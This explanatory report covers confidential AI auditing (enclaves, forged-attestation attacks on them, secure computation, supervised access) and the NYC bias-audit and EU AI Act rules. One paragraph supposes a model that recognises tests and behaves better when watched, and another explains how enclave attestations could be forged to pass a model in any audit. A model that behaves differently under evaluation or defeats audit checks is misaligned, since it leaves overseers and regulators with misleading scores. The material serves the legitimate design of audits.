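An enclave can keep both the weights and the tests secret. It is a part of a processor, or now often a whole virtual machine, that the chip isolates from everything else on the computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the company that runs the computer shouldn't be able to read it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves for audits in which the model's owner and the auditor don't trust each other.

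### How an enclave shows what it is running

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. *Double Blind Evals* explains that the chip derives a signing key from these numbers and that the manufacturer publishes a certificate for that key. When an enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software it loads and signs the hashes. The signed statement is called an attestation.

Before sending any data, the owner and the auditor each check that the attestation's signature matches the manufacturer's certificate and that its hashes match software they have approved. They also check that the attestation contains a random number they have just sent, which shows that it isn't an old one. The hashes identify the software only if its source code is public and anyone who rebuilds it gets the same hashes. Otherwise, an auditor knows that the enclave runs some fixed program but not which one.

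Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, stresses that an attestation certifies only that the right model processed the unaltered input under the right rules. It is therefore no evidence that the test itself was good.

### The protocol

In Attestable Audits, the auditor and a regulator first agree on a test program and test data. The audit then runs as follows:

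1. A fresh enclave starts, creates a pair of encryption keys, and includes the public key in its attestation. Only the enclave can decrypt what others encrypt with that key.
2. The owner uploads its encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test program and data.
3. The enclave decrypts and hashes both uploads. It runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can tamper with the rest of the enclave.
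4. The enclave releases a single score $R$ with a new attestation, and both go into a public log.

The attestation is a signature by the chip on

$$\big(H(\text{weights}),\ H(\text{test program and data}),\ R,\ \text{hashes of the enclave's software}\big).$$

It plays the role of the audit statement in a zero-knowledge audit, with the chip's signature in place of the proof.

Customers later use a second enclave, which fetches the entry from the log and runs a model only if its hash matches. Each reply comes with an attestation linking the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit score. If a reply shows that the audit missed a problem, the customer can take this attestation to the regulator as evidence. This requires the provider to serve all its customers from enclaves, but the auditor then knows which model produced every reply, whereas proofs are too slow for more than spot checks.

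### The prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. On CPUs alone, they ran Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, with its weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions, and ToxicChat, which tests for toxic replies. For comparison, they also ran the rounded model outside an enclave and a more precise version on a GPU.

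| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | GPU, no enclave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by about 10%, but doubled the price because it needs a larger machine, part of which is reserved for the host system. Nearly all of the remaining cost gap with the GPU comes from running without one. The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this figure is for a processor outside an enclave. At the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours in the enclave and about 8 minutes on the GPU.

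Running a model in an enclave shouldn't change its answers, and the 1.2-point difference in accuracy between the first two columns is well within the margin of error for 500 questions. The 7.5-point gap with the GPU has other causes, mainly the rounding and a shorter input limit. The grading program also couldn't read some replies, and excluding them raises the enclave's accuracy to 57.4%.

In an optional first step of the protocol, an enclave rounds the full model and attests that the small version came from it. The provider can then serve the full model and present the small one's score as an approximation. A regulator shouldn't accept that approximation, because rounding could make a model look safer or more dangerous than the version customers use.

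### Enclaves on GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPUs with enclave support could reduce the overhead to about a factor of five. The overhead is now far lower. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a performance loss of about 1 to 3% when running language models on Nvidia's B200 GPUs, and 10 to 13% when training them. They ran models with 229 billion and 397 billion parameters, and the smaller of these lost about 1.5% on four GPUs.

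The loss is small because the calculations inside the GPU run at full speed, and only the traffic to and from it needs encryption. Each instruction sent to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a test program that sent about 181 instructions for each step of writing text, each step took 2.41 times as long in the enclave. Bundling the instructions into one cut this to 1.04 times. Standard software that doesn't bundle instructions can lose 30 to 40%.

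Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and did not test whether the protection holds. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* similarly advertises up to 98% of unprotected performance, but NVIDIA makes the chips, so it is not a neutral source either.

Model size still limits the use of enclaves. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published in May, describes current enclaves as unsuitable for large-scale use of the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, should ease this limit by joining 72 GPUs into one protected domain.

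### The first double-blind audit of a company's model

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced an evaluation that *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model of this class. In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator doesn't see the weights and the company doesn't see the prompts.

The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran in an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, an independent institute for AI audits, tested it with prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. OpenMined, a nonprofit, wrote the software that coordinates the model's owner and the testers. According to its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class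 AI model*, Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the replies. An earlier trial in 2024 by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

Secret code was harder to handle than secret data, because both sides need to know what the enclave's program does, but the owner's code for running the model and the evaluator's grading method can both be trade secrets. The proposed solution is to let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. These functions can do arithmetic but cannot send data out of the enclave.

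An evaluator's code could also leak the weights through its results. A score out of 500 carries at most 9 bits of information, while an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight has 32 billion bits, so a single score is harmless. Full replies can carry much more, so an owner that lets them leave the enclave has to check the code that writes them.

In the pilot, Gemini depended on proprietary code that would have taken too much work to replace, so nobody outside Google could check all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the attestations, and the enclave was in Google's own cloud. The arrangement should be good at keeping test prompts from accidentally entering training data, but it would be much weaker if Google were determined to read them.

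### Attacks on enclaves

The auditor's conclusion depends on attestations being impossible to forge. Two research teams published ways of forging them in September 2026 alone.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small circuit board from $159 worth of parts. An attacker who installs it on a server's memory connection can block chosen writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the old data still decrypts correctly and contains nothing to show that it is out of date.

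With Intel TDX, the attacker can use the board to start an enclave with any software and replace its recorded hash with an approved program's. The chip then signs a false attestation. A dishonest owner could run a fake test program that passes every model, and the log entry would look genuine. The board can also help an attacker switch someone else's enclave into debug mode and read its memory, which could expose the weights or the tests. Installing the board takes one brief visit to the server, and the rest of the attack happens in software.

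XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP enclaves that needs no physical access. It lets whoever controls the server's software read and change an enclave's memory or forge its attestations. Another software attack, *SKYFALL*, extracts data from AMD's enclaves through traces left in the processor's cache.

The chip makers treat the two kinds of attack differently. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue attacked Intel and AMD servers with a device that reads memory traffic. They recovered keys that sign attestations, and could make work on an unprotected GPU pass Nvidia's check. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025), named after the attack, that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

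AMD does fix flaws that software can exploit, such as the one described in its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*. It also once patched a physical attack that it considered out of scope, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. Treating physical attacks as out of scope may suit a cloud customer who mainly fears hackers, but it suits an audit badly because the company with physical access to the server may be the one that wants to cheat.

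Enclaves can also fail because of the software around them. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could let a user verify a genuine enclave and then divert the user's data to a compromised machine. None of the seven countermeasures tested prevented this. The attack could expose an evaluator's prompts even if every chip worked as designed.

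Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes another gap, in a system Meta built for WhatsApp. An attacker could add fake devices to the hardware list the enclave reads at start-up and use them to read protected memory without invalidating the attestation. Meta now verifies the list at start-up, so tampering changes the attestation. An auditor should therefore ask who has examined the whole system as well as which chip it uses.

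### Who should host the machine

Because of these attacks, it matters who can physically reach the server. An owner who hosts it could forge a pass or read the tests, and an auditor who hosts it could steal the weights. The best host is a cloud company independent of both. A zero-knowledge proof avoids the problem, since the weights never leave the owner's computers and the auditor doesn't have to trust any chip.

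Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. This makes results harder to forge but secrets easier to steal. Suppose that each of three types has an independent 5% chance of being broken. The chance that an attacker can forge all three results is $0.05^3$, or about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one enclave leaks the weights and tests is

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%.$$

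The risks aren't really independent either, since DDRop interferes with both Intel's and AMD's enclaves.

Proofs could serve as a second check on the enclave's result. The enclave would record hashes of all prompts and replies. The evaluator would then reveal a random 60 of 1,000 prompts and require proofs that the committed model produced the recorded replies. If 5% of all recorded replies did not come from that model, the chance of finding at least one would be $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. The evaluator could not reuse the 60 revealed prompts but could keep using the other 940, as long as the enclave had kept them secret.

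### Computing on hidden weights and hidden tests

Secure computation can hide the weights from the auditor and the tests from the model's owner without special chips. Multiplication is the difficult step because the owner holds the weights and the auditor holds the inputs. In an example where numbers wrap around at 100, the weight is $w = 3$ and the input is $x = 5$. Beforehand, a helper gives the random numbers $a = 7$ to the owner and $b = 2$ to the auditor. It also splits the product $ab = 14$ into 9 for the owner and 5 for the auditor.

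1. The owner sends $w - a = -4$, which wraps around to 96. The auditor sends $x - b = 3$. The random numbers hide $w$ and $x$.
2. The owner multiplies the auditor's message by $w$ and adds its part of the 14, which gives 3 × 3 + 9 = 18.
3. The auditor multiplies the owner's message by $b$ and adds its own part, which gives 96 × 2 + 5 = 197, or 97 after wrapping around.

The two results add up to 115, which wraps around to 15, the product of 3 and 5. Neither side reveals its result. Each uses its own as input to the next step, and they combine only their halves of the final score.

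This takes a lot of work because a model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, and steps such as comparing two numbers take many more messages than a multiplication. Alternatively, the auditor can encrypt its inputs and the owner can compute on them without decrypting them, as pvCNN does for image classifiers.

Secure computation is practical for logistic regression, as in *Blind Justice*. For language models, Bicakci wrote in April 2026 that fully encrypted inference was impractical by several orders of magnitude, and that secure computation between several parties had similar problems. Even a 1,000-fold slowdown would reduce the GPU in the prototype's comparison from 202 tokens per second to one every five seconds, and 1,000 replies of 363 tokens would take three weeks. But Bicakci also thought zero-knowledge proofs were prohibitively slow for models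 with tens of billions of parameters, a judgement that FlashProve made out of date seven months later.

As in *Blind Justice*, a dishonest owner could also change its half of a result, and the checks that prevent this add overhead.

### What a human investigator can do

All these methods run checks that somebody has already written as a program, whereas an investigator can start without knowing what to look for. Suppose a lender proves that its demographic parity gap is 8 points, below a limit of 10. An investigator who reads the refused applications might notice that many come from employees of the same few cleaning companies, and might then find in the training data that the lender had labelled those employees as bad risks without evidence. A proof could have tested for this only if someone had thought to include it.

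Casper and colleagues consider query access insufficient for a rigorous audit, so they want auditors to see the weights as well as documentation, training methods and the company's own test results. They discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards to limit leaks. In practice, an auditor might work on the company's premises or over a monitored connection, under a confidentiality agreement.

Access to a model's inner workings may also help with models that recognise when they are being tested. An investigator could look for a signal inside the network that rises when the model recognises a test, suppress it, and run the test again. If the rate of harmful replies then rose from 2% to 45%, the original score would have been misleading. Once the investigator has found the signal, measuring its effect is a fixed calculation, so the model's owner could prove the result in zero knowledge. For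 a new version of the model, someone would have to check that the signal still means the same thing.

Few outsiders get such access, and *Double Blind Evals* reports that the evaluators who obtain the weights of leading models mostly have close ties to a developer. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes a scale from AVERI on which assurance rises with the auditor's access.

Supervised access has weaknesses that proofs don't. The public has to trust the investigator's report of the result, and the owner's staff may see every test. The owner could also prepare a harmless copy of the model for the visit, so the investigator should check that the weights on the machine match the owner's public commitment.

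Enclaves could give auditors deeper access to a model without letting them take its weights. Tinfoil (2026), which provides such enclaves, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain in which the auditor's program can work directly on the weights, but only agreed results leave the enclave.

Such an investigation would probably be slow. In OpenMined's system, both sides have to approve every program before it runs, so the owner can veto a question. In the Gemini pilot, legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing time. A regulator could set a deadline for approvals and publish the refusals.

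| | Zero-knowledge proof | Enclave | Secure computation | Supervised access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden from the auditor | Weights | Weights | Weights | Little |
| Hidden from the owner | Nothing, once proving starts | Tests, and replies if the auditor wishes | Tests | Little, if staff watch |
| Whom one must trust | Nobody, if the cryptography and its software are sound | The chip maker and whoever can reach the server | In simple versions, both sides to follow the protocol | The investigator, and the owner to show everything relevant |
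| Cost | About 72 times the GPU time of ordinary processing with FlashProve | 1 to 3% extra on well-configured GPUs | Orders of magnitude more for language models | Staff time: four reports in about three years for Upstart |
| Largest model shown | 400 billion parameters | 397 billion in speed tests; Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an audit | Image classifiers in pvCNN | No technical limit |
| New questions | A new proof for each, with the owner's help | New code that both sides approve | A new protocol run that both sides join | Immediately, within the agreed access |

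A proof is usually the better choice for a lending model, because it is fast enough and new applicants can replace those the lender has seen. For a language model with secret test prompts, an enclave on independent premises is currently the most practical option.

*Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (Tang, 2026) proposes combining several methods. Every version of a model would have a hash in its name, and an enclave would record the complete safety tests. The developer would also place the weights in escrow, to be released under conditions fixed in advance, such as when public models have overtaken the model on every tracked risk. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model produced particular replies. Escrow would add a deterrent to fraud that the other methods lack, because anyone could eventually rerun the tests and expose a forged attestation, but by then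 customers would have been using the model for months or years.

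## What bias-audit and conformity laws ask for

A confidential audit helps a company comply with the law only if it establishes something the law requires. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires yearly bias audits of software that employers use to screen applicants for jobs or promotions. The EU's AI Act covers many more kinds of system, including credit scoring, but its main duties for lenders don't apply until December 2027.

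### Independent auditors in New York

The law's text, published on intro.nyc, defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor. The details are in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An auditor is not independent if it:

- has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool
- works for the employer or the tool's vendor during the audit
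- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either of them.

New York City doesn't approve auditors, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A vendor may commission the audit of its own tool and coordinate the data collection. So companies can look for a lenient auditor, as long as the auditor has no ties to them.

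Employers also judge for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by a person.

### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor computes each group's selection rate, the share of its members that the tool selects. The impact ratio is then

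$$\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}.$$

The auditor does this by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. These figures come from the worked example in the city's rule:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
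| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

The rule's example contains a mistake. In its table of combined categories, the tool selects 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 Hispanic women, or 172 of 395 people. The table by race has 13 more Hispanic applicants but 32 more selections, which is impossible because each applicant can be selected only once. With the combined figures, the Hispanic ratio is 0.84 instead of 0.97. A proof that computed every table from the same committed records would have prevented the mistake.

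Impact ratios for very small groups mean little. The tool in the example selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.00. If those men all score 90 and those women all score 60, an employer that interviews only people who score above 80 will interview 50 men and no women. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Local Law 144* that the median measure cannot reliably detect bias, and show it failing on real recruitment data. (They work for Holistic AI, a firm that carries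 out these audits.) A zero-knowledge proof that the ratio was computed correctly would miss the same bias.

### Which records count

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use. Employers that use the same tool can pool their records. An employer can rely on the pooled result if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool.

If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data. The city has not defined statistical significance, and for test data it requires only that the published summary explain why the auditor used it and where it came from. Employers may limit historical data to certain periods or regions, but the audit should explain why.

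Auditors may not infer anyone's race or sex, so they can't use the surname method that Meta and LinkedIn use. Auditors have to leave out applicants who didn't report this information.

Employers must post on their website the date they began using the tool and a summary of the audit. The summary must include the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in unknown categories, and the size, rate and ratio of each group. The law has no pass mark and, according to the city's FAQ, requires no specific action after a bad result. Other laws still forbid discrimination, and US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of it, as a rule of thumb.

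### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for these summaries. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, but had found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. These counts don't show how many employers are breaking the law, because employers without an audit may have decided that the law doesn't cover their tools. Earlier researchers called this situation "null compliance".

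Many of the audits they did find were poor. In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. In some, the reported selection rate didn't match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table. One auditor had made up test scores with a random number generator. Some employers also posted apparently identical results, presumably because they had pooled their data, so readers couldn't tell how any one employer used the tool.

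53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. The true share could be higher, because 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If a tool selected $s$ of $n$ known members of a group, and $x$ applicants are unknown, the group's selection rate could be anywhere between

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}.$$

The city's worked example has 250 applicants whose demographic group is unknown. If they were all Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170/640, and their impact ratio would drop from 0.84 to 0.51. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8 in this extreme case. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

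DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the state comptroller, which called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". City officials had examined 32 posted audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the responsible department. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, and will ask for interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. Each violation can cost an employer up to $1,500 a day.

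### What a proof could add in New York

An auditor with historical data doesn't need the weights, since the ratio depends only on who applied and whom the tool selected. Most of these audits therefore don't risk exposing the weights, which zero-knowledge audits are mainly designed to protect. The applicants' records may still be confidential, but the employer could commit to them and prove the ratios without handing them over.

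A proof would rule out arithmetic errors and ratios above 1. With pooled data, each employer could also prove its own ratios without showing its records to the others. Proofs of inference would add evidence that the recorded results came from the tool. They would be most useful with test data, because the auditor could choose the test applicants after the vendor had committed to its model. Nobody could then pass off random numbers as the model's scores.

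A zero-knowledge proof can't recover missing answers, and it doesn't show that the employer included all of its records. It also can't establish that an auditor is independent or that an employer was right to think the law didn't cover its tool. These problems did more harm in New York than secrecy about weights did.

The law doesn't seem to prevent an auditor from using proofs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. But a valid proof alone would not be enough, because the law requires an impartial evaluation by an auditor.

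### Which EU dates apply now

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and has substantively amended it once, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which fall into two groups: those for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit assessment, and those tied to products regulated by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

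| Rules | Apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Use of sensitive data to detect bias | Already in force |
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect are exempt from them unless their design changes significantly. An earlier commitment to a lender's weights could show whether they have changed, but not whether the change was significant.

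### Accuracy, data and conformity

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout their lifecycle, but the Act sets no minimum. The provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) must declare the level and the metric in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires providers to test a system before it goes on the market, against metrics and thresholds set in advance. This requirement is the closest to what a zero-knowledge audit proves. A lender could register the metric and the threshold, then prove the result in the commit-sample-prove order. Someone would still have to judge whether the threshold was appropriate.

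Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also examine the data for bias and document, among other things, how it collected and labelled the records. A proof can show that committed data has particular averages or group sizes, but Luck and colleagues showed that forged data can pass checks on these statistics.

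Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to establish that the system meets the Act's requirements. For some systems, this involves a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a national authority. Among the uses in Annex III, notified bodies currently cover only biometric systems, so lenders and makers of hiring tools assess themselves. Much of this assessment concerns documents and internal procedures. A proof could support the figures in the documents and would be most valuable to outsiders, who otherwise have to take the provider's word for them.

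Here are the main duties in both laws and what a proof could contribute to each:

| Duty | What it calls for | What a proof could show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York: impact ratios | A number on given data | The ratios follow from the committed records |
| New York: source of the data | A documented process | Which committed file the auditor used, but not how the employer compiled it |
| New York: independent auditor | A human judgement | Nothing |
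| EU: declared accuracy | A number on given data | The committed model reaches it on the test set |
| EU: tests against preset thresholds | A documented process and a number | The result and, with a public register, that the threshold came first |
| EU: representative data | Mostly a human judgement | Selected statistics of the committed data |
| EU: quality management | A documented process | Very little |
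| EU: "appropriate" accuracy | A human judgement | Nothing |

### Who may see the data and the model

When a notified body is involved, Annex VII of the Act gives it full access to the training, validation and test data it needs for its work. It can also get access to the trained model and its parameters, but it must give reasons for its request, and only after other reasonable ways of checking conformity have proved insufficient.

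A lender that assesses itself still answers to market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce the Act, even though it has no notified body to deal with. Article 74 gives these authorities full access to the documentation and the datasets. They can demand the source code if they need it to assess conformity and if tests and documents have not been enough.

Only the European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026) that the Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 lets it request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It may do this to investigate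 systemic risks, or to check compliance if the documents it has requested are insufficient.

The 2026 amendment also extends the Commission's role to many applications built on such models, if the same corporate group makes both. The Commission's AI Office can request information about these applications, inspect premises and impose fines. If the law requires an outside conformity assessment for one of them, the Commission is also responsible for that assessment.

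### Sensitive data under the new Article 4a

A lender needs to process data on race to measure a racial gap, and EU law normally restricts this. The restriction covers "special categories" of data such as ethnic origin, health and religion, but not sex or age. The Act already had an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to companies that use such systems and to makers and users of other AI, if processing the data is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias.

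The conditions are strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits re-use and access, and protects the data with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

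The ban on access by others makes it hard to send the data to an outside auditor. A zero-knowledge proof fits this condition well, because the records stay with the lender and the auditor learns only the gap. It is less clear whether the secret shares used in *Blind Justice* would count as a transfer, since each share alone is a random number. Article 4a also doesn't specify how the ban fits with the authorities' right to see datasets.

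However, the lender could falsify the data before committing to it, and an independent survey to check the data would need its own legal basis.

The lender must delete the data and can't prove anything new about it afterwards, so the regulator should decide which measures it wants before the deletion. A proof that anyone can verify would remain valid, but an ordinary spreadsheet of results could no longer be checked against the records.

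### ZKMLOps: proofs in a compliance workflow

Companies that want to use proofs for compliance also need a procedure for producing and storing them. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, present one called ZKMLOps. Their example is a bank that must show an auditor that its credit scores come from an approved model:

1. The auditor sends a request, and the bank's engineers record the purpose of the audit, the model and the proof system, with reasons for their choice.
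2. The software hashes the compiled model, including its weights. It also commits to a set of inputs that the regulator has approved.
3. The bank proves that the committed model produced a particular score from one of the approved inputs.
4. The auditor verifies the proof and combines it with other evidence before deciding on a certificate.

In the paper's workflow diagram, the audit returns "compliant" if the proof shows that the declared model produced the score. That label is misleading, since a discriminatory model would get the same answer. The text is more accurate because it includes a separate check by the auditor that the proved statement matches what the regulator requires.

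Scaramuzza and colleagues evaluated only proofs of inference, using logistic regression on Adult, a small neural network on German Credit, and five sizes of the image classifier MobileNet v2. They did not run a fairness audit or prove accuracy on a test set, and no real bank or regulator took part. Proving one output took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds for the two small models. ZKMLOps itself adds about half a second to an audit, so managing the proofs shouldn't be an obstacle.

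The times for the five image classifiers need confirmation. Each comes from a single run, and all are about 7.8 seconds, although the largest classifier does 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest. Scaramuzza and colleagues explain that the toolkit, ezkl, padded all five computations to the same size. But South and colleagues needed 142 seconds with ezkl for a network with less than a third of the largest classifier's parameters.

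ZKMLOps doesn't show that customers get the audited model, so Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend adding enclaves, signed logs or a tamper-proof record of every input and output. They also leave it to the bank's engineers to check that rounding errors are too small to matter legally. An auditor should verify this independently.

### Evidence or an excuse

Scaramuzza and colleagues see proofs as a way to resolve the conflict between transparency and secrecy. Their case is strong when the law requires a number that the company would otherwise publish without evidence. For example, a lender that assesses its own conformity could prove its model's declared accuracy to customers and advocacy groups, who have no right to see the model.

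Proofs could also weaken oversight. Under Annex VII, a notified body gets the model's parameters only if other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and the authorities' access to source code is subject to similar conditions. A company could argue that a valid proof makes such access unnecessary. Even if it lost the argument, it might delay access for months, during which investigators couldn't look for problems that nobody had thought to request a proof about.

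The disagreement is over whether a proof is enough to answer the authority's question. It can be enough when the authority asks whether a committed model reaches 90% accuracy on a particular test set, but not when it wants to find out what is wrong with a model. Lawmakers could avoid most of the danger by stating that a proof never limits or delays an existing right of access.

### Official acceptance

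New York's rule and FAQ don't mention cryptographic proofs, so an employer has no official assurance that the city would accept one. NIST's work on zero-knowledge proofs concerns the cryptographic schemes, so a finished standard would help a regulator decide whether a proof is secure, but not whether it covers the right model, data and measure.

Public bodies have already worked with evidence that hides some of the underlying information. The US Justice Department agreed to a settlement in which the outside reviewer of Meta's housing ads saw only totals with noise added, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested a Google model inside an enclave. Neither case involved a zero-knowledge proof of a model's score, but both suggest that authorities will accept such evidence if they have agreed to the method beforehand.

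In Europe, the easiest route to such an agreement may be harmonised standards, the technical standards that support EU laws. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. The standards for high-risk AI are late, which leaves time to specify what a proof must contain. At a minimum, the standards should require the commit-sample-prove order and later spot checks on the model customers get.
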